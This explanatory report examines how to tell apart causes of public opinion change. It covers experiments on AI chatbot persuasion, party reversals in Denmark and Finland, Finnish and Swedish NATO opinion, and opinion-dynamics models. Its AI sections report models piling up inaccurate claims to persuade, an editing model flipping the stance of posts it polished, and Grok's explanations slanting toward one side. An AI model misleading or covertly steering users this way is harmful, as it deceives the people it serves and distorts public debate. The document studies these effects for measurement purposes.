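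They then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. That figure comes from comparing the eight instructions, which also differ in other ways, so adding a claim to a conversation would not necessarily add 0.3 points.

Settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI system with web access rated all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations the AI made 22.5 claims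 on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. A model explicitly told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims than the same model told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce claims soon runs out of true ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use facts on four models in August 2025, but found no overall advantage. The instruction slightly helped three of the models and cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. The study is more useful for its comparison with ordinary campaigning. On letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, a campaign video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised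 it by 20.3 on average. These points are changes in the percentage of people in favour, so they are not on the same scale as the 0-to-100 ratings in the British experiments. Someone whose agreement rises from 20 to 40 has moved 20 points on that scale without becoming a supporter.

The companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, dealt with real elections. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues report that the conversations changed people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would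 try to persuade them, which may not be true outside an experiment. It also cites a commentary on the study by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such models can spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other even when instructed to be truthful.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Whether 9 or 10 points is a lot depends on how much a skilled person could change people's views in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by offering human persuaders large cash prizes. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The study also included professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed. All of them chatted by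 text with members of the public, who rated their agreement on the same scale from 0 to 100. The effects below are in points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
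| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without this limit, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

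It is not clear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without examining any of them. In the last case, someone could change their opinion and feel they had learned a lot, although the facts hardly influenced them. An observer who saw only the rise in agreement could not tell this apart from learning.

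### How long the effects last

If opinion returns to its earlier level within days, a survey taken later will miss the effect. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the work by Lin and colleagues.

A longer follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people who had talked with an AI, a debater or another persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

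These results fit the panels, in which most people who changed an answer later drifted back to their old one. They also help to rule out that participants were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. For Eastmere, they imply that a survey taken the day after a campaign would record nearly all of its effect, while one taken the following year would record very little.

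### Signatures without changed minds

The people who act on a message may not be the people whose opinions it changed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

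The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan how and when they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

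Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among existing supporters. An AI campaign could therefore fill Eastmere's consultation with genuine supportive comments without changing anyone's view of the charge, so an adviser should not use the number of comments or signatures to estimate how many people an AI has persuaded.

These experiments measured low-stakes behaviour among people taking a paid survey. In the experiment that compared AI with canvassers, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

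### Informed or misled

Suppose one chatbot tells residents of Eastmere about the measured pollution outside their children's schools, and another repeats the camera firm's invented figures about child deaths. Each could raise support by 10 points. An experiment that measured only the change in support could not distinguish the new information from the manipulation.

In the contest with debaters, participants said afterwards whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. Asking residents whether they feel well informed therefore can't replace checking whether what they heard was accurate.

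The size of a shift doesn't show whether the messages behind it were accurate, since striking but true news can cause a very large shift and a small one can rest entirely on a lie. The adviser has to obtain the messages and check every claim in them that can be checked. It will often find a mixture of true and false claims. In the most persuasive conversations of the *Science* study, a typical participant heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in a single sitting. The adviser also has to look for omissions, because a chatbot can get every fact right while mentioning every benefit of the charge and none of its drawbacks.

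When a message mixes true and false claims, it matters whether the false ones made a difference, and a second experiment can test that. The adviser would randomly pick half of the people who had heard the message, tell them which claims were false, and ask both halves about the charge again. If support stays the same in both halves, people probably had other reasons for their support. If it drops among those who received the correction, the drop is a rough measure of how much support depended on the false claims, because some people may dismiss the correction and others may turn against the charge out of annoyance at having been deceived.

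### From an experiment to a city

An experiment measures the effect on people who received a message. To estimate the change in a whole population, one has to allow for those who never received it and for the part of the effect that has worn off:

change in the population = effect on those exposed × share exposed × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot raises support for the charge by 10 points among the residents who discuss it, 5% of Eastmere's adults do so, and 40% of the effect remains when the next survey takes place. Then

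10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

Support would rise from, say, 40% to 40.2%. To detect a change that small, each survey would need about 480,000 respondents, more than the population of most cities. The change could still matter if support stood at 49.9% and the council were waiting for a majority.

The same calculation can test a proposed explanation. After its audit and its allowance for cohort replacement, the adviser had about 6 points of Eastmere's rise left to explain. If a chatbot shifted the people it talked to by 10 points and 40% of that effect lasted, it would have had to reach 150% of the city's adults, which is impossible. Even if the survey had taken place the next day, with the full effect intact, 60% of adults would have had to talk to it. If far fewer did, the chatbot explains at most a small part of those 6 points.

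Of the three factors, exposure is by far the least known. Experiments with capable models mostly find effects between about 8 and 20 points. The share of the effect that lasts seems to be 30% to 40% after a month and about a seventh after five to ten months. The share of a population that has a long political conversation with a persuasive AI could be anywhere from half a percent to 50%, which would make the change in the example anywhere from 0.02 to 2 points. In the *Science* study, participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still received their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so people who start such a conversation may well stay in it. No survey experiment can measure how many would start one without being paid.

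The multiplication makes some further assumptions. It assumes that the people a chatbot reaches are similar to the participants in the experiment. If the residents who choose to discuss the charge are mostly cyclists who already support it, the effect will be smaller than 10 points. It also assumes a single conversation. Weekly conversations might renew the effect each time it begins to fade, but no published follow-up has tested this. And if opponents of the charge run their own chatbot, the effects of the two campaigns may largely cancel out.

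The adviser can narrow the range by asking in the next survey whether people have discussed the charge with an AI, and what it told them. Companies that run chatbots could give a better count from their records, if they were willing. Neither source would cover an AI that edits the posts people read, since residents could be exposed to it many times a day without knowing.

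## Real events and party reversals as natural experiments

The outbreak of a war or a party's overnight policy reversal is a natural experiment when it changes what people hear, either at a known moment or for only some people, without anyone having arranged it for research. Some people follow the news closely and others miss it, so any change in opinion reflects how far the news travelled, which a survey experiment cannot show. The weakness is that nobody assigned people to groups at random, so researchers have to find a substitute for the control group.

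### Difference-in-differences

If a leader changes position, the voters of other parties can serve as the comparison. They live through the same months and read much of the same news, but the leader who moved is not theirs. The calculation subtracts their change from the change among the leader's supporters:

effect of the cue = (supporters after − supporters before) − (others after − others before)

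Eastmere's adviser still has to explain a rise of about 6 points, from 40% to 46%. Suppose that half the city votes for the mayor's party. Support among her party's voters rose from 38% to 48% after she endorsed the charge, while support among everyone else rose from 42% to 44%. The effect of her endorsement is (48 − 38) − (44 − 42), or 8 points among her party's voters. Because they are half the city, the endorsement accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 came from something that moved both groups, perhaps the air-quality measurements.

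All of this assumes that the two groups would have moved alike if the mayor had said nothing, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. It fails if the measurements covered mainly the districts where her voters live, because their support would then have risen faster anyway. It also fails if other parties' voters turned against the charge because she backed it. Suppose support in both groups had been heading for a 5-point rise, and resentment of the mayor limited the rise among other parties' voters to 2 points. Her real effect on her own voters would then be 5 points, not the estimated 8.

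Nobody can observe what would have happened without the endorsement, but several earlier surveys can show whether the two groups' opinions had been moving together before it. A researcher also has to sort people by the party they supported before the speech. Otherwise, residents who already liked the charge might join the mayor's party afterward and make it look as if the party's voters had changed their minds. With 1,000 people in each Eastmere survey, the margin of error on those 8 points is nearly 9 points. Interviewing the same people each time would reduce it.

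### Two reversals in Denmark

Parties rarely reverse themselves on a major issue, and when they do, researchers usually have no record of what voters thought just before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the political scientist Rune Slothuus guessed that Danish parties would soon have to propose welfare cuts, so he began asking a panel about possible cuts before any party had proposed them.

Two of his guesses came true. The centre-right government of the Liberals and Conservatives had repeatedly denied any plan to cut unemployment benefits, but on 25 May 2010 it agreed with the Danish People's Party to halve the maximum period for receiving them from four years to two. It had also ruled out changing a popular early retirement scheme, until the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, used his New Year's speech on 1 January 2011 to propose abolishing it.

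*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, by Slothuus and Bisgaard, uses five rounds of interviews conducted around these events. On both issues, opinion among supporters of a party that had reversed its position moved about 15 points relative to similar citizens whose party had not. Many of these supporters went from opposing the cut to supporting it, so the parties did more than strengthen the views of people who already partly agreed.

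Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev give figures for six rounds in *Politiske partier som opinionsledere* ("Political parties as opinion leaders"). They followed the 1,024 people who answered every round, grouped by the party they chose in the first. The table shows the percentage in favour of each cut among voters of the two governing parties and of the three left-wing parties that opposed both cuts.

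| Interviews | Shorter benefits: government voters | Shorter benefits: left-wing voters | Less early retirement: government voters | Less early retirement: left-wing voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 57 | 11 | 57 | 26 |
| April 2010 | 57 | 14 | 59 | 29 |
| June 2010 | 74 | 15 | 67 | 34 |
| January 2011 | 67 | 15 | 84 | 29 |
| June 2011 | 68 | 12 | 78 | 24 |
| November 2011 | 74 | 15 | 79 | 30 |

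For unemployment benefits, the formula gives (74 − 57) − (15 − 14), or 16 points, over two months. For early retirement it gives (84 − 67) − (29 − 34), or 22 points, because support for the cut rose 17 points among the government's own voters and fell 5 points among left-wing voters. A year after June 2010, left-wing voters' support for cutting early retirement had dropped by 10 points, more than chance would explain. The 17-point rise is therefore a better measure of how far the prime minister moved his own side, while the 22-point figure better describes how far the speech drove the two sides apart.

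### Whether the Danish leaders caused the change

The government might have reversed because the facts had changed, and its voters might have reacted to the same facts. Public finances were in real trouble, and people seem to have responded to this. Support for cuts to early retirement rose by 10 points among government voters and 8 among left-wing voters between February and June 2010, before any party had reversed on the scheme. After the speech, the two groups' opinions diverged. If worry about the deficit had still been driving opinion, left-wing voters should have continued to increase their support for cuts.

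That argument is good but not conclusive, because a deficit may trouble people who dislike public spending more than people who value it. Slothuus and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis may have made cuts easier to accept, and that cuts suit right-wing voters anyway. They point to 2005, when the new leader of the Social Democrats proposed trimming early retirement with no crisis under way and against the leanings of the party's own voters. Those voters moved by about as much. Slothuus had studied that episode in *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion* (2010).

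Another possibility is that the leaders were following their voters. In February 2010, 57% of government voters already wanted shorter benefits, so the government may have felt safe in proposing them. This could explain why it chose that policy, but hardly why support stayed flat until April and then rose 17 points by June. The early retirement case is weaker evidence against this possibility, because government voters were already moving towards cuts before the speech, and almost seven months passed between the interviews on either side of it.

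Comparing the two parties' voters offers a further test. The speech was more of a reversal for the Liberals, because the Conservatives had long hinted that they would like to abolish early retirement. Liberal voters moved 21 points and Conservative voters 11. A general reaction to the deficit would not obviously produce that difference, though Conservative voters started higher, at 74%, and had less room to rise.

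These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the party's name from that of its arguments, as a factorial experiment can, because the prime minister gave reasons along with his new position. In Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, Slothuus says he thinks voters were learning about the issue from their parties rather than following blindly. Left-wing voters could hear the same reasons and were not persuaded, so the reasons persuaded only people inclined to trust the prime minister or share his priorities.

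The new opinions lasted. In November 2011, after the government lost an election, 74% of its former voters still favoured shorter benefits. Most of the effects in persuasion experiments faded within months, but those participants usually heard a message once, while Danish voters could hear their party defend its new position for a year and a half.

### A cut that Finnish government voters came to accept

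A decision in Finland tested whether left-leaning voters would follow their parties in supporting a welfare cut. In December 2020 the centre-left government decided to abolish the "retirement tube", which let older unemployed workers draw earnings-related benefits until retirement age. In the same week, parliament raised the school-leaving age from 16 to 18, an expansion of welfare that the governing parties' voters already liked.

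For *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (2025), Nemčok, Wass and Vesa interviewed 2,106 people that September and 1,701 of them again in February 2021. In September, most government voters opposed abolishing the tube. By February, support had risen by 17 to 22 percentage points among the voters of every governing party except the Left Alliance, where it rose by 6. On a four-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, government voters moved 0.41 of a step towards the cut and opposition voters moved 0.13, a difference of 0.28. The difference for the school reform was 0.26. Left-wing government voters moved about as much as centrist ones, as did workers aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose the benefit.

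The comparison group also received party cues. The National Coalition, a right-wing opposition party, backed abolishing the tube, so some of its voters may have been following their leaders too, which would make 0.28 an underestimate. Every opposition party opposed the school reform, so 0.26 may partly reflect opposition voters following their leaders against it.

A larger problem is that the first questionnaire asked about "policy proposals", while the second told people that parliament had recently approved the reforms. Nemčok and colleagues changed the wording deliberately, so that everyone would know, but it meant that the survey itself gave the cue to anyone who had missed the news. The new wording may also have led some people to accept the reforms because they had already been approved. The result shows how government voters respond when they know what their side has done, and probably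 overstates how far opinion had moved among Finns who had not been reminded.

Nemčok and colleagues acknowledge that two rounds of interviews also cannot show whether government and opposition voters' opinions had been moving in parallel beforehand. They also analysed only people who stayed on the same side, which excludes anyone who abandoned the government in anger over the cut, but this matters little here because only 30 people had moved to an opposition party. In *Putting partisan influence into political context* (2023), the same three researchers found that strongly attached supporters followed their party on the unpopular reform sooner than weakly attached ones did. A survey taken soon after a reversal could therefore miss later opinion change among weakly attached supporters.

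### When influence runs against the leader

The Danish left-wing voters who moved away from the government's position were reacting to a party they already opposed. In Swedish towns, a party's success seems to have turned residents in general against its main policy.

Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2021), in *Backlash in Policy Attitudes After the Election of an Extreme Political Party*, studied the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party that wanted much less immigration, in 290 municipalities between 2002 and 2012. They used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing municipalities where the party just won a further seat with those where it just missed one. Under proportional representation, the last seat on a council can depend on a handful of votes, some of them for other parties. In their worked example, 54 extra votes win a small party its first seat. The two groups of municipalities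 should therefore be similar, so a later gap in attitudes is probably due to the seat. Comparing all the places where the party did well with those where it did badly would be misleading, because existing hostility to immigration wins the party votes.

One more seat for the party reduced the share of residents with negative attitudes to immigration by 4.1 percentage points in one national survey and 1.8 in another. The surveys asked different questions. On average, 54% of people gave the negative answer in the first and 23% in the second, so the drop was about 8% of the usual level in both. A simple comparison of towns would have suggested that the party's success made residents more hostile, while comparing each town with itself over time would have suggested no effect.

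Carlsson and colleagues found two likely reasons. When the party won an extra seat, the chance that one of its seats would stand empty or be held by at least three people in turn rose by 28 percentage points. Local newspapers also mentioned the party 13% more often, frequently alongside words such as "racism". Residents may have been responding to new information about how its councillors behaved, or taking a cue from hostile newspapers.

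In the second survey, the effect disappears if people who called taking fewer refugees a "good" proposal are grouped with those who called it "very good", so some residents may only have softened their view by one step. The surveys also cover the whole town, and the party won less than 6% of the national vote in these years, so its own voters could have followed it while a larger number of other people reacted against it.

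Small parties do not always provoke a backlash. In a draft of the same research, *Do Politicians Change Public Attitudes* (2016), an extra seat for an anti-nuclear party lowered local support for nuclear energy by 3.3 points, as the party wanted. The published version omits this finding, so it deserves less weight. Still, an adviser should not assume which way a leader will move opinion. If an unpopular politician endorsed Eastmere's charge and support fell, residents might have learned nothing new about the charge.

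### Finland and NATO

Finnish opinion on joining NATO, the Western military alliance, was steady for three decades. *Finland and Sweden's Move to NATO* (Forsberg, 2022) reports that support never exceeded 30% and was often below 20%. It was 28% in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and a poll that month found 53% in favour. Support rose to 62% in March and 76% in May.

Most of Finland's leaders changed their position on NATO after the public did. Only two parties in parliament had favoured membership before 2022. In February, President Sauli Niinistö still did not expect a quick decision, and in April Prime Minister Sanna Marin had not yet stated her position. By then a majority of members of parliament supported joining, and in May parliament voted 188 to 8 to apply. Tiilikainen, in *Finlands väg till Nato* ("Finland's road to NATO"), writes that the parties changed course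 under heavy pressure from civil society, which was exceptional in a country that usually trusts authority on foreign policy. Public support first jumped before most leaders had changed their position, so the jump can hardly have been a response to them.

Difference-in-differences is little help here because the invasion left no group of Finns unaffected. Earlier crises provide a rougher comparison. Weckman (2023), in *Public opinion and NATO*, used surveys that had each asked roughly 1,000 Finns the same question since 2005. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, support rose so little that chance could explain it, though more people said they were unsure. Support rose clearly after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and much more after the invasion of 2022. The response grew with the apparent threat to Finland, as we would expect if people were reacting to events.

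It is less clear what people had learned. In *Four rounds of the Finnish NATO debate* (2023), Forsberg finds practically no new arguments in the 2022 debate. People had known for years that membership might deter Russia, and the invasion made that reason more persuasive. Weckman cannot tell whether Finns were responding to a worse security situation or merely thinking about security more. Support for membership slipped back after 2014 even though Russia kept Crimea, which suggests that the earlier rise was partly due to attention.

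The later rise has proved more durable. For *Guarantees for multifold security concerns* (2023), Amadae, Wass and colleagues interviewed 2,877 Finns in June 2023 and 2,038 of them again that November, and found support almost unchanged. But the war was still in the news, and Finland had joined NATO in April, so people were judging an alliance they already belonged to.

Forsberg sets out four factors behind the shift in *Bottom-up foreign policy* (2024):

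- **A rational basis for changing one's mind.** Resistance to membership had been common but not deep, and events gave people a reason to reconsider.
- **Urgency.** Before the war, Russia had demanded that NATO stop admitting members, which threatened Finland's option of joining later.
- **An emotional push.** The invasion reminded Finns of the Winter War of 1939, when the Soviet Union attacked their own country.
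- **The consensus effect.** Finland has a strong tradition of agreement on foreign policy, and once opinion had turned, very few people held out.

The first two fit the definition of new information well. The third combines a new event, the invasion, with an old memory. The fourth is not information about NATO or Russia. Someone who joins a majority because it is a majority may have changed their mind, or may only have stopped saying what they think.

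The poll dates give a rough idea of how much politicians' cues, the visible consensus and news of the war could each have contributed. Of the 48-point rise between January and May, 25 points had appeared by the February poll, before most leaders moved. The other 23 came while politicians were declaring their support, the majority was becoming obvious and the war was getting worse. Polls alone cannot show how much of those 23 points came from each cause.

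Leaders had also influenced the 28% figure in January. Forsberg describes a loop in which the public opposed membership because leading politicians did, and the politicians opposed it because the public did. The invasion may have shifted opinion so quickly partly because it broke this loop.

### The order of events in Sweden

Forsberg writes that experts would have expected the Swedish public to change first, then Sweden's leaders, then Finland's leaders, and the Finnish public last. That expectation was reasonable, since *The defence of Finland and Sweden* (2018) had noted that Swedish opinion on defence changed dramatically over 25 years, while Finnish opinion fluctuated much less. But the Finnish public changed first. A long record of stable opinion therefore doesn't show that nothing could change it.

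In Sweden, most polls had found more support for NATO membership than opposition even before the war, and the shift was smaller. In March 2022, 47% were in favour and 33% against, but a clear majority said they would support joining if Finland did. That month Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson said that a Swedish application would destabilise the region. By mid-April she was indicating that Sweden might apply if Finland did, and 53% supported membership that month. The public and the prime minister changed their positions within weeks of each other, so monthly polls cannot show who followed whom.

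The question about Finland is more informative. A Finnish application would change Sweden's situation by leaving it the only Nordic country outside the alliance. It would also be an endorsement from a neighbour that many Swedes trust. Pollsters who asked about an application in advance could estimate its effect. Eastmere's adviser could do the same by asking residents whether they would support the charge if the next town introduced one, though people do not always predict their own reactions well.

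### Signs that separate a cue from information

| What to look at | Suggests a cue | Suggests new information |
|---|---|---|
| Order of movement | Leaders move first | The public moves first, soon after an event |
| Partisan gap | It widens when a leader speaks | It stays about the same |
| Change across groups | Only the leader's supporters move | All parties' voters move the same way |
| What happens if the leader turns back | Supporters turn back too | Opinion stays where it was |

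The **order** in which leaders and the public change their positions is misleading when leaders can see a shift coming. A mayor with private polling could endorse the charge a week before a published survey records a rise in support, and would then appear to have caused the rise. Annual surveys may not show the order at all. If Finns had answered only Weckman's yearly question, the public and the parties would seem to have changed at the same time.

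The partisan gap can widen because the same fact matters more to one party's voters. If a new study showed that the charge would cost commuters far more than expected, and most commuters voted for the opposition, the gap would grow even if no party leader commented. The size of the gap at one moment also doesn't show why opinion shifted. In November 2023, 98% of National Coalition voters supported NATO membership, compared with only about half of Left Alliance voters, but support had risen in both parties since the invasion.

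**Movement in every group** can come from party cues if all the parties give the same cue. Slothuus sees this in Denmark's response to the coronavirus pandemic, when parties across the spectrum backed the restrictions and so did their voters. Manipulation can also cause it, since the camera firm's invented figures could frighten parents whichever party they support.

**A leader turning back** is the least often observed of the four and the easiest to misread. After the Danish election of 2011, the Social Democrats and their allies entered government and had to carry out early retirement cuts they had opposed. Support for the cuts among left-wing voters rose from 24% to 30%, just short of statistical significance. Those voters may still have relied on cues, because the parties reversed apologetically, under pressure from another party, and Slothuus and colleagues think a bolder announcement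 might have had more effect. Opinion based on information can also revert when attention fades, as it did in Finland after Crimea.

The signs are more convincing together because a rival explanation would have to account for all of them. In the Danish benefits case, opinion was flat before the announcement, then jumped within two months, but only among supporters of parties that backed the cut. In Eastmere, a 10-point rise among the mayor's voters and a 2-point rise among everyone else suggest the same explanation, but with only two surveys the adviser cannot check whether the groups had been drifting apart for years.

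That gap is hard to fill later, because people asked today what they thought last spring may adjust their memories to fit their present view. The adviser would do better to copy Slothuus and ask a panel now about the policies that leaders might reverse next, such as the price of the charge, the exemptions and how the money is used. Most of the answers will never be needed, but if the mayor reverses her position on one of these policies, the adviser will know what her voters thought before she spoke.

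## Mathematical models of how opinion spreads and reacts

An experiment can measure how far a message moves the people who receive it, and a party's change of position can show how far a leader moves her voters. Those people then talk to friends who never heard the message, and the council may change its policy in response, which alters what residents ask for next. Mathematical models trace these later effects step by step. They are good for testing whether a cause could produce a shift of a given size, but much worse for identifying the actual cause.

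### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published one of the best-known models of opinion in 1990. In it, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their own initial view and the current opinions of the people around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i at step t, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is the view they start with.
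- λᵢ (lambda) is person i's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their initial view. Someone with a stubbornness of 1 never moves, and someone with 0 only follows others.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. The shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means that the model sums over everyone i listens to.

Suppose Anna starts at 0.2 on Eastmere's charge and Ben at 0.8. Each has a stubbornness of 0.5 and listens only to the other. After one step both are at 0.5 (for Anna, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). Because they still give weight to their initial views, they then move apart and eventually settle at 0.4 and 0.6. Setting everyone's stubbornness to zero gives the older DeGroot model, in which lasting disagreement comes mainly from a lack of communication. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains that in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, disagreement is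 more likely to come from people's attachment to their initial views. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), opinions always settle if chains of influence connect everyone and people keep giving some weight to their initial views.

Anna and Ben's average stayed at 0.5. If Ben's stubbornness is 0.9 instead, they settle at about 0.48 and 0.77, and the average rises to 0.63. Conversation alone, without any published report or speech, can therefore move a city's average when people on one side are more stubborn or have more listeners.

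*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, treats a person's initial view as a fixed private opinion and the changing view as what the person expresses. Interpreted this way, the model allows for preference falsification.

Each of the four causes enters the equation at a different place:

| Cause | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| New information | The initial view xᵢ(0) of everyone who learns the fact, which the model otherwise holds fixed |
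| Cohort replacement | One person leaves and another enters, with a different initial view, stubbornness and set of contacts |
| Elite cue | The opinion xⱼ of a leader whose stubbornness is 1, weighted by the attention Wᵢⱼ that followers give her |
| Manipulation | Several places: invented figures alter initial views, fake accounts add stubborn "neighbours", and altered messages change what i believes j thinks |

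The model cannot be used to distinguish true claims from false ones, because no term in the equation represents whether a claim is true. An experiment that measures only the change in support has the same limitation.

### AI that edits what people write

Some platforms offer AI that rewrites the messages people send each other. This rewriting leaves no argument for an adviser to check, unlike a chatbot that argues a case. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured which way such editing pushes opinion. They gave nine language models human-written sentences and Twitter posts on 13 contested topics, and asked them for a finished post that kept the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each original and its edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

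When the models edited posts on a topic, they usually moved them in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, pushed Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics. If editing only made posts clearer, supportive posts would score higher and opposing ones lower, and the changes would tend to cancel out.

Those averages leave out posts that changed sides. When Gemma polished posts opposing feminism, 61% came out in favour of it, while only 0.4% of supportive posts flipped the other way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. One sarcastic post called cracking summer ice alarming but ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model turned it into a sincere warning with a hashtag calling for climate action. Most writers would reject such an edit, which is why Tsirtsis and colleagues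 excluded flips from their main results. But if a consultation tool tidied thousands of comments before officials read them, the writers would have no chance to reject its edits.

The software that produced the scores classified about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly, so some of the flips may be scoring errors. One check suggests that the overall pattern is real, because a model's bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed when the researchers told it to take a conservative viewpoint. But asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for testing its edits. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was only 0.41, and the models' edits went against atheism even though they expressed support for it.

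In the same paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues audit a feature on X that lets users ask Grok, xAI's model, to explain a post without changing it. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each, and collected 1,170 claims. Another AI model judged which side each claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half agreed and 4% opposed. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

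They did not check whether the claims were true, so the facts may have happened to favour the pro-life posts. A further test counts against that explanation. One of the four guidelines in X's instructions asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenged mainstream narratives where necessary. When it was removed, the bias was no longer statistically significant, although the posts and the facts were the same. A platform can therefore change the slant of its explanations by editing one sentence, though the size of the bias may not apply elsewhere because the posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic.

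### The invisible neighbour

To estimate the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues add the AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. People no longer read a neighbour's opinion x but an altered version of it:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

Here ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged, and 1 − m is how far it pulls every post towards that point. Putting this into the earlier equation gives

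xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) m Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − m) ν

The last term is exactly what a neighbour whose opinion is fixed at ν would contribute. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone without being influenced in return.

Suppose everyone in Eastmere starts with an opinion of 0.50 on the charge, and an AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80, so m is 0.9 and ν is 0.80.

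1. A resident at 0.50 writes a post, and the AI changes it to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.53. One edit shifts a post by 0.03.
2. Give every resident a stubbornness of 0.3. Since they all start alike and read similar posts, a single number x describes them. At each step the new opinion is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × (0.9x + 0.08), which simplifies to 0.206 + 0.63x.
3. Starting from 0.50, opinion moves to 0.521, then 0.534, then 0.543.
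4. It stops moving when x = 0.206 + 0.63x. Then x = 0.206 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.56.
5. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the new opinion is 0.122 + 0.81x, and it settles at 0.122 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.64.

An edit of 0.03 has grown into a shift of nearly 0.06 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, because residents write their next posts from opinions that earlier edits have already moved, and the AI then edits those posts too. Only residents' attachment to their initial views limits the shift. With no stubbornness they would end at 0.80, the AI's own position. Above a stubbornness of about 0.47, the final shift would be smaller than a single edit. The average is the same if residents start with different views that average 0.50, as long as they are equally stubborn and each has as much influence on others as others have on them.

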